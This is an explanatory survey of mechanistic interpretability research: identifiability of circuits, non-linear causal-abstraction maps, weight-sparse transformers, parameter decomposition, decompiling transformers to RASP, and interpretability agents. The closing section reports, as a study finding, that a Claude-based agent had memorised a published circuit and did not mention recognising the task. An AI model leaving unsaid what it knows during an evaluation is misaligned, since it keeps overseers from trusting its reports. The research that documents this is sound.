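*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network partly as being able to use its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs". Testing this requires some protection against hindsight, because researchers usually form a hypothesis from a sample of inputs and revise it when it fits badly. Redwood did this with induction heads, so the final score of 86% is partly a result of the revisions.

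A better test is to write down the predictions first and then run the network on inputs outside that sample. The predictions should cover the network's answers, its mistakes and the effects of interventions, and the researchers should decide in advance how many errors would count against the hypothesis. The model with random parameters in the Alpaca study shows why new inputs are necessary. The search seemed to find some structure in it, with accuracy of up to 69%, but none of this carried over to new conditions.

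The explanation of Alpaca passed part of such a test, because the directions found with one price range also worked with another. But the researchers used only ranges between $2.50 and $7.50 wide, since Alpaca made too many mistakes on narrower and wider ones. Checking a price against both limits gives the right answer for a range of any width, so the proposed algorithm would not make these mistakes. A harder test would be to predict, before running Alpaca, which of the excluded ranges it gets wrong.

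## Can several different algorithms fit the same network?

A good match between an algorithm and a network is strong evidence only if other algorithms would have matched badly. Researchers usually test only a few algorithms, as in the Alpaca study.

Statisticians study the same problem as identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together allow only one value for it. For example, if every receipt from a café shows only the total for one coffee and one cake, no number of receipts will reveal the price of each item. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the chosen test.

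Several explanations of the same network are not a problem if they cover different behaviours or differ in detail. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible when they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, yet give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Researchers found the Clock and Pizza algorithms in different networks, so they are not competing explanations of the same one.

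### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is "(A or B) and not (A and B)". Another is "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". The answers are the same but the intermediate quantities differ:

| A, B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
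|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Their example network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit. For each set of neurons and connections, they deleted everything else and checked whether what remained still computed XOR. Eighty-five circuits did so perfectly.

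They then labelled the neurons in each circuit with logical operations, choosing a threshold above which a neuron's activation counts as 1. A set of labels was valid if every neuron's activations fitted its own label and the labels of the neurons feeding into it. Each circuit had an average of about 536 valid sets, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values, testing each group with interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 perfect matches altogether.

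Repeating the experiment with wider networks and other logical functions produced many more explanations. Going from two to five neurons per hidden layer raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

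Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, though the number stopped falling at about four functions. This gives some hope for language models, which use the same parts for many tasks. But a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s also had many explanations, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Where the extra explanations come from

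The totals probably overstate the disagreement. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 valid sets of labels. One neuron is labeled "not both" if the threshold is −0.003 and "neither" if it is 0.321. Its activation must therefore be highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are 1. The neuron is better described as tracking how many inputs are 1, and it has two possible labels only because the method reduces three levels of activation to two.

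Some of the 24 differ only in cases that never arise in normal use. Two of them, for example, have the same labels for the hidden neurons and differ only in how the output depends on the last two, P and Q. The output is "not P" in one and "Q and not P" in the other. These rules give different results only when P and Q are both 0, which doesn't happen for any of the four possible inputs.

A researcher could create that situation by patching. P is 0 on the input (0, 1), and Q is 0 on (1, 1). If the researcher patches the value of P from the first input into a run on the second, "not P" predicts an output of 1 and "Q and not P" predicts 0. The labelling method left this question open because it used only ordinary runs. But interventions don't remove every ambiguity, because all 159 matches with algorithms had passed intervention tests.

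A network can also do the same thing in more than one place. If it computes "A or B" in one layer and copies the result to the next, an algorithm that uses "A or B" will correctly match it in both places. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models contain many parallel mechanisms, and that several combinations of them can each be enough for a task without any one being indispensable. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example. In such cases, researchers should describe all the mechanisms and specify when each one matters, rather than pick one explanation.

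### A map that can match any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues searched for matches using the network's neurons as they were. Researchers often re-encode the activations first, because a variable may be spread over many neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the test is meaningless if the re-encoding is unrestricted.

Let φ be a reversible map that turns a layer's activations h into the same number of new coordinates, z = φ(h). If z comes from the base input and z′ from the source input, a swap of the first coordinate is

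h_patched = φ⁻¹(z′₁, z₂, ..., z_d)

In distributed alignment search, φ is linear, essentially a rotation. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if φ can be any reversible map, then every algorithm that solves the network's task matches the network perfectly under some φ. The proof needs five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as all possible texts do.
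- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random parameters almost certainly meets the second one.

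The proof builds the algorithm into the map. Since every input produces different activations, the map can give each new coordinate a number that identifies the whole input, and any intermediate quantity can be worked out from that number. In an ordinary run, φ⁻¹ restores the original activations. After a swap, the coordinates come from two different inputs, a combination that no ordinary run produces. The map can turn this combination into any activations not already assigned to other coordinates, so the proof chooses ones that make the network give the answer the algorithm gives for the same swap.

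With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 9) as the source, the network that adds three digits should output 12 after the swap if it first computes a + b, since (4 + 5) + 3 = 12, and 15 if it first computes b + c, since 1 + (5 + 9) = 15. One map turns the mixed coordinates into activations that lead to 12, and another turns them into activations that lead to 15. Both maps can score 100% on the same network because each is in effect a table with an entry for every pair of inputs, and the network only has to be able to output the number in the table.

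### Perfect scores on untrained models

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. For φ, they used a reversible neural network.

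The interchange intervention accuracy was close to 100% for models of every size before training, when their parameters were random. After full training, it was still close to 100% for the two larger models but lower for the two smallest. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they can't do this task. The map had probably learned the task itself. The answer is always one of two names, and the map only has to produce activations that favour the correct one.

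The simpler check of comparing the model's ordinary answers with the algorithm's would have exposed the problem, because an untrained model's answers don't match. But this check can't help with a trained model that does the task well, because its ordinary answers match those of every correct algorithm. A flexible enough map can make the results of the swaps match too.

### What linear maps assume

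Most studies avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. The researcher chooses one rotation for all pairs of inputs, and that rotation determines the result of every swap. As the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned the task, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most complex map scored close to 100% throughout.

Sutter and colleagues tested this more directly with small networks whose algorithm they had chosen. The task combines three yes-or-no facts, P, Q and R. The formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always give the same answer, but have different intermediate values. The researchers trained one network to use the intermediate values of the longer formula and another to use those of the shorter one. With linear maps, the best scores at the layer they had trained in this way were approximately:

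| Algorithm built into the network | Score for "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" | Score for "Q and (P or R)" |
|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | 100% | 75% |
| Q and (P or R) | 65% | 100% |

With linear maps, the right algorithm scored higher in both networks. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored nearly 100% in both networks, so the test could no longer distinguish them.

This answers the theorem well if the network encodes its variables linearly. If it doesn't, a linear test could reject the correct algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing such a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. The helix that models use to represent numbers is not a clear exception, because it lies within a few dimensions that a linear map can swap all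 at once, but Sutter and colleagues count it as evidence of non-linear encoding.

Linear maps can still mislead. The dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues found was linear. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task. Allowing only linear maps also doesn't rule out the 159 matches in the XOR network, because those matches used the neurons without any re-encoding, which is stricter than allowing every rotation.

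### Testing on new inputs

A map that has memorised answers should fail on inputs unlike those in its training data. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate sets of names for training and testing. The non-linear map failed on the untrained model but still scored 100% on the trained model, where the linear map did reasonably well.

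Another experiment points to memorisation. It used a small network that compares pairs of vectors, and an algorithm whose only intermediate value was a copy of the first vector. The non-linear map scored over 99% on its own training data when that data contained 1,000 examples, but no more than 55% when it contained 1.28 million. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but the map trained here apparently lacked the capacity to match it.

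New inputs help expose matches with untrained models but do less to separate two correct algorithms in a trained network. In the experiment with P, Q and R, the non-linear maps matched both formulas even on new inputs. XOR has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so researchers have none to hold back for testing and would have to look for new interventions instead.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

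Some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Under the definition in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), any circuit is a faithful interpretation of itself, but that interpretation is not very useful.

Preferring simple explanations helps most against complicated maps between the algorithm and the network, provided that researchers count the map as part of the explanation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) does count the rule that matches interventions on the algorithm with interventions on the network. If the map includes a table of a million answers, the explanation is then very long, even if its algorithm fits on one line.

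The complexity of the map may also reveal something about the model. On the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage, from random parameters to the end of training. Later in training, maps with one or two layers were enough. However, Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy. A linear map that scores 95% might be better evidence than a non-linear one that scores 100%, or it might be missing part of the mechanism. Researchers debated the same question about probes years earlier without settling it.

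Simplicity did not identify a single explanation for the tiny networks. The 24 sets of labels for one circuit all use the same neurons and connections, so none is smaller than the others. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They are right to be cautious, because training does not always find the simplest method. For example, it may produce a memorised table of leap years instead of a short rule.

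### Deciding where the variables are

Researchers can also limit the choice by deciding which parts of the network hold which variables before comparing algorithms. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) assumes that researchers have already assigned a block of coordinates to each concept, and proves which re-encodings preserve every explanation built on those blocks. Researchers can re-encode each block separately, in any reversible way, and can rearrange the coordinates if they keep track of which block each belongs to. Any re-encoding that mixes blocks breaks at least one explanation, though it may leave others intact.

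For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 and represent two separate concepts. Someone replaces them with

y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂

y₂ = x₂

This loses no information, since x₁ = y₁ XOR y₂. But reading x₁ now requires both coordinates, and setting x₁ to 0 means setting y₁ to whatever value y₂ has, instead of giving one coordinate a fixed value.

Under the theorem, two researchers who use different coordinates within the same blocks don't have rival explanations. It also rules out the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof, which puts information about the whole input into every coordinate. But researchers still have to find the blocks, and feature dictionaries trained on the same activations often differ. The theorem also gives no basis for choosing between explanations that use different blocks, as many of those for the XOR network do.

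### When several descriptions are acceptable

Researchers could also accept more than one description. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. If understanding a network means being able to predict its behaviour, which is part of Sharkey and colleagues' definition, it matters little which of several equally predictive descriptions researchers use.

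The descriptions have to agree on more than the cases already tested. For example, the short and full leap-year rules give different answers for 1900. The two accounts of the XOR network predict the same output for every possible input, but they predict different effects from a patch. When several descriptions pass a test, researchers can look for a case where their predictions differ and test that. This is a practical way to rule out many of the extra explanations in small networks.

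Comparing hypotheses by their predictions is harder with unrestricted maps, because each map defines its own swaps. The map for a + b and the map for b + c change the adding network's activations in different ways, so the predictions of 12 and 15 are about different experiments and don't conflict. To compare the two hypotheses, researchers would have to choose an intervention, such as ablating a particular neuron, before fitting either map, and then work out what each hypothesis predicts.

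## Can networks be trained or decomposed so that their algorithms are readable?

Ordinary training rewards a network only for good predictions, so nothing steers it towards a method that people can follow. To make the algorithms easier to read, some researchers train models with far fewer connections, split a trained model's weights into simpler parts, or try to turn a transformer into a program.

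### Models with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron has thousands of connections to the residual stream. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started by keeping all the weights and gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights were nonzero by the end.

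A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons. To test whether this made circuits smaller, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark to close a string.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They trained a mask that keeps or removes each node, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They fixed the removed nodes at their average activation over the training text.

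Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal that is active on any opening quotation mark, and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. A person can check all nine connections, but the same components have 41 connections to the network in total, so the description leaves out most of what they might do elsewhere.

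### A circuit that predicted its own failures

In another task, the model has to close a list with "]" if it is flat and with "]]" if it is nested. Gao and colleagues found that the model does this by averaging. Suppose bᵢ is 1 when token i is an opening bracket and 0 otherwise. One attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text so far and computes approximately

d = (b₁ + b₂ + ... + bₙ)/n

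A later head acts as a threshold, and raises the logit of "]]" only if d is high enough.

With a threshold of 0.15, this would work well on short lists. After 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives 0.1 and two give 0.2. But after 40 tokens, two give only 0.05, so a nested list looks flat. An unmatched bracket before a flat list raises the average and can make the list look nested.

The full model made both mistakes. It predicted "]" on long nested lists and "]]" on a flat list when the researchers put extra opening brackets in a comment above it. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. That is some evidence that they average brackets too, although different methods can produce the same mistake.

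This is one of the best examples of a predictive description in a language model. The mistakes follow from the procedure itself, whereas in the study of line breaks in Claude, researchers found misleading inputs by looking at what the attention heads do in other kinds of text.

The description is still a simplification. The six channels it covers have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day per circuit. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

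### Pruning can invent a circuit

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked interpretable. But the pruning method sometimes found circuits that the full model did not use.

In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that would predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. This rule is arbitrary, and the model had no reason to learn it from its training stories. Pruning still found about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10.

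Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". A circuit can get this right by matching the pronoun to the first name's gender. It can also choose the pronoun of the gender opposite to the second name's, which works when the two people differ in gender. Drori pruned one model 100 times on these prompts, and 77 of the resulting circuits did the task well. Many of them used the second method, so they failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model got 81% of the same-gender prompts right, so it could not have been relying on that method.

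Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori thinks averages might give more faithful circuits, but circuits found with averages needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. Gao and colleagues' predictions about long lists do not depend on pruning alone, because they tested them on the full model.

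Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights rather than task circuits. They removed a weight, found the text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%, and the rule covered no more than half of all tokens.

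| Model | Weights set to zero | Other weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' Python model | about 99% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Dense version of the story model | none | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | none | 0.4% |

The difference between sparse and dense models is large, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

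### What sparse models cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because AI chips get their speed from multiplying large blocks of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered through a block. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

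Making the neurons' activations sparse takes less compute. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLPs keep only their most active neurons, and finds that most neurons then respond to one thing. Making the model moderately wider seems to compensate for the loss in performance. Sparse activations make neurons easier to label, but they don't by themselves reduce the number of connections between them.

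Setting weights to zero after training may not make a network's algorithms easier to read. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that circuits in vision transformers pruned this way used a slightly larger share of the attention heads and MLP units than circuits in the unpruned originals. The weights may need to be sparse while the network is learning its algorithm.

If companies keep deploying dense models, a sparse model is useful mainly for what it reveals about dense ones. Gao and colleagues therefore trained some sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's before every attention or MLP layer. They trained the pair to match the dense model's predictions even when a forward pass started in one model and finished in the other.

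To test a bridge between the sparse and dense models, the researchers gave both models a string that began with a double quotation mark. They changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model to "single" and used the bridge to translate this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test with two kinds of line ending had a weaker effect. So the two models seem to share some intermediate quantities, but the tests don't show that both models compute those quantities by the same steps.

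Circuits found in a sparse network may not match those in a dense network trained on the same task. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a 416-million-parameter transformer to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. They compared the circuits in the dense version with those in a version where 75% of the weights were zero. The connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than chance. The attention heads seemed to overlap much more, but this overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally important heads at random.

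### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition rewrites the weights of an ordinary trained network as a sum of simpler parts, leaving the network's behaviour unchanged. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. It treats each mechanism in a network as a vector with one entry for every parameter.

Suppose a layer turns the input (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, x₁ + 3x₂). Its weight matrix has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and there are many ways to split it. Here are two:

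| Split | One part produces | The other part produces |
|---|---|---|
| By input | (2x₁, x₁) | (0, 3x₂) |
| By output | (2x₁, 0) | (0, x₁ + 3x₂) |

In this approach, a good decomposition has to be faithful, minimal and simple. Faithful means the parts add up to the original weights, which is true of both splits. Minimal means the network needs as few parts as possible for each input. For the input (5, 0), the split by input needs only its first part to produce the correct output, (10, 5), while the split by output needs both parts. If the layer usually receives inputs with only one nonzero number, the split by input is better.

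Requiring each part to be simple rules out a trivial answer in which the whole matrix is a single part and no input needs more than one.

The original method used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered, but gradients often predict the effect of removing a part poorly. Each part also took as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradient estimates with a direct test. It trained a second network to predict which parts the original network needs on each input, then weakened the other parts by random amounts and checked that the output stayed the same. To save memory, it built the parts from rank-one matrices, written uvᵀ. Such a matrix measures its input along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u.

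### A whole language model in 10,000 pieces

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a team led by researchers at Goodfire applied a third version of the method to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, leaving out only the ones that convert tokens to vectors and back. After training, about 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token.

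The main change was to replace random tests with the most damaging ones the researchers could find. For each piece c, the second network predicts an importance g_c between 0 and 1. The test then runs the model with the weights

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, where g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

A piece with an importance of 1 must stay unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. An optimiser searches for the allowed strengths that change the model's output most, and training adjusts the pieces to reduce that change.

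Such a strict test matters because a lookup table can perfectly pass a weaker one that always removes all the "unimportant" pieces at once. The table has a separate piece for every text in the training data, and each piece gives the right output on its own text and means nothing anywhere else. It fails when some of the other pieces stay in place, because they interfere with the output. One of the method's developers thinks Drori's misleading circuits have a similar cause. Anyone who can remove many nodes at once can include important ones whose effects cancel, and so get almost any result.

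If the pieces pass the strict test, researchers can explain the model's behavior on different texts separately and then combine the explanations, which is hard to do with attribution graphs. The pieces from this model passed only in part. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging strengths and 25 after 160 steps.

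The model also loses accuracy when it runs on fewer pieces:

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The last figure is close to OpenAI's estimate for its sparse autoencoder on GPT-4. The autoencoder replaced the activations at a single layer, while these pieces replace almost the entire model, but GPT-4 is also much larger.

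### Mechanisms and representations

Goodfire argues that feature dictionaries treat each layer's parameters as a black box, because they are trained only on the layer's inputs and outputs. A dictionary might have a feature for "elephant" without showing which weights produce or use it. A transcoder models the step from input to output, but it is a much wider network than the layer it replaces and may get the same results in a different way. By contrast, any combination of the pieces in a parameter decomposition is a possible setting of the original network's weights.

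In principle, this could also help with Bushnaq's imaginary model of a thousand animals and fifty attributes. The weights that look up facts about elephants could form one part, and the weights that respond to furriness could form another, so researchers would not have to choose between listing animals and listing attributes.

The method can also split attention layers, where a computation often involves several heads. In the small language model, the pieces of these layers typically span more than one head. One pair of pieces in the second layer detects "it" together with a verb such as "is".

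Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model closes an angle bracket after "< u , v". Simple pruning left a circuit of 14 pieces that correctly predicted ">", but this circuit failed completely when an optimiser chose how to weaken the other pieces. On a shorter version of the prompt, a circuit needed 162 pieces to withstand this kind of test. Even so, the small circuit included pieces that matter, since removing two of them from the full model cut the probability of ">" from 55% to 5%, and the model predicted other closing symbols instead.

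In another test, the researchers edited the model by hand. They found a piece that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its output direction to favour "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They had correctly predicted the effect of changing part of the network, although they chose the example because it looked easy. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning caused fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in other text.

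Bushnaq and colleagues say they haven't recovered the model's algorithm. Their graphs show how strongly one piece influences another, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can compute the model's output from a graph alone. The missing functions are largely in the MLPs, where several pieces feed into the same neuron and its nonlinearity combines them. The researchers have only preliminary results on how simple these combinations are.

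### Larger models, one matrix at a time

The developers called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" when they announced it in a May 2026 post (narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026). In an independent test on larger models, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the method to a single weight matrix in Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model four texts on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

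Their own method scored 62% on the same matrix. It trains a feature dictionary and a weight decomposition together, so that each piece of the matrix is active exactly when its matching feature is. It also compares the pieces with the matrix's output instead of measuring their effect on the model's final prediction. Cao and colleagues used it on one matrix in Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, it found pieces that match the known steps for identifying indirect objects, including the detection of repeated names.

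This makes the method easier to scale, but gives up part of what made parameter decomposition attractive. The pieces now depend on a dictionary of features and share the problems of such dictionaries. Cao and colleagues also dropped the tests that weaken pieces in different combinations, because these had mixed or negative effects on their results. Those tests were the main protection against a decomposition that works like a lookup table.

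Both methods also rely on the model using different parts for different inputs. A reply in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that the method would struggle to separate circuits that are all active on every token.

### Writing transformers as programs

A program is the most familiar way to describe an algorithm. In 2021 Gail Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a programming language whose basic operations resemble the parts of a transformer. "Select" compares every pair of positions, as attention does, and marks the pairs that match. "Aggregate" combines the values at the marked positions. Other operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does.

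To reverse the word "cab", a RASP program numbers the positions 0, 1 and 2. It subtracts each number from 2, which gives 2, 1 and 0. For each result, it selects the position with that number and copies the letter from it, which produces "bac". If the program subtracts from the word's length minus 1 instead of from 2, it works for a word of any length.

Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains how Tracr writes comparisons into attention matrices and stores functions as lookup tables. Because the programmer knows a compiled model's algorithm in advance, researchers use these models to check their tools. Miller and colleagues, for example, tested circuits on a compiled model that tracks the proportion of "x" characters. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), researchers compiled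 randomly generated programs to train another network to recover code from weights.

Compiled models are a poor guide to trained ones, however. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, attention in compiled models goes entirely to one position instead of spreading over several, and the models often have more layers than they need. A tool that works on compiled models could still fail on trained ones.

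*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes Friedman and colleagues' Transformer Programs, transformers trained under constraints that allow them to be converted exactly into code. Each variable must take one of a fixed set of values, and attention must select positions outright. A person can then read the code and use it to predict every answer, including the wrong ones. But the code describes only the constrained model, and an ordinary transformer might learn the same task differently. When Weiss and colleagues compared RASP programs with the attention of trained transformers, the match varied and was only partial for reversing a string.

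### Recovering programs from trained models

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from transformers they had trained in the normal way. They first rewrote each network as an equivalent program in a version of RASP. This required substituting a fixed linear operation for the step that rescales the residual stream, which changed some models' behaviour very little and others' too much.

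The first program is usually far too long to read, because it has separate variables for every path through the network. For a model with four layers and four heads per layer, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, the program had 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then removed everything that had little effect on the answers and replaced the remaining matrices with standard operations where they could. This left three lines, which count the characters and output the one with the highest count.

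Other programs were nearly as short. The program for copying strings without repeated characters is an induction head, which the method found without specifically searching for one. The program labels each position with the character before it, finds the position whose label matches the current character, and outputs the character at that position.

A program for nested brackets makes an interesting comparison with Gao and colleagues' circuit. It too averages over the text so far, but it also tracks the marker that appears once at the start of every string. If f stands for the share of tokens of each kind, it allows another opening bracket only when

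f(open) − f(close) < 4 × f(start)

All three shares shrink in proportion as the text gets longer, so the comparison gives the same result at any length. The Python model used a fixed threshold, which is why it made mistakes on long lists. A reader who has both procedures written out can work out which model will fail on long inputs before running either.

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They expected to find short programs only in models that still worked on the longer inputs, since a short general method should not depend on length. The results mostly agreed:

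| Kind of task | Worked on longer inputs | Program recovered | Did not work on longer inputs | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The researchers attribute the failures in the last column to the models, which they think probably use tangled methods that no short program describes. This is plausible, but the extraction method can also be at fault, since it failed on five models that did work on longer inputs. For nested brackets, extraction succeeded at maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but failed at 3, because that model did not work properly after the change to its rescaling step.

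The recovered programs are not exact either. Huang and colleagues counted a program as successful if it matched all of the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. The models were also tiny, with at most four layers, and encoded positions in a way that most current language models have replaced.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied. They suggest looking inside language models for short programs that perform individual tasks, and cite induction heads as a sign that some exist. To extract one, researchers would first have to separate it from everything else the model does, and the method has so far worked only on models that perform a single task.

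## Can machines find and check the explanations?

Gao and colleagues needed about a day to explain each of their small circuits by hand, and a large model can use hundreds of thousands of neurons on a single token. People can't explain a frontier model at that pace, so researchers have started giving the work to language models. AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested. Explaining a circuit is harder than describing a neuron because the agent has to work out what each part contributes to a task that many parts perform together.

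### How an interpretability agent works

An interpretability agent is a language model that can run experiments on another network. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one from Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it 20 prompts for a task and a list of the components in the circuit that earlier researchers had found for that task. The agent had to explain what each component does.

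For each component, the agent reads the results so far, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments. It can look at where a head attends, use patching, or use the logit lens, which turns a vector from the middle of the model into token probabilities as if it were the final one. If the given prompts aren't enough to answer a question, the agent writes new ones. For example, the prompts for the GPT-2 name task all involve giving something, so it tried "Sarah talked to" to see whether a head depended on the verb. The agent took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls to settle on a description. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions.

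Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six published circuits and used GPT-5 to compare its explanations with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed batch of results and wrote its explanation in one go. Haklay and colleagues argue that comparing explanations with published ones is a poor test, so the result may not mean that the agent's extra experiments were useless.

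One reason is that Claude remembered the GPT-2 circuit. When the researchers asked about the circuit without providing any data, Claude listed the heads by number and described their roles. It had not mentioned recognising the task while working as an agent. To test how much it relied on memory, the researchers mixed scrambled data into the experimental results. Its accuracy fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. Claude was therefore using the evidence, but either memory or an ability to see the pattern through the noise could explain its steady accuracy when less of the data was scrambled.

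The published answers can also be wrong. Researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently support that label. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this result would lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

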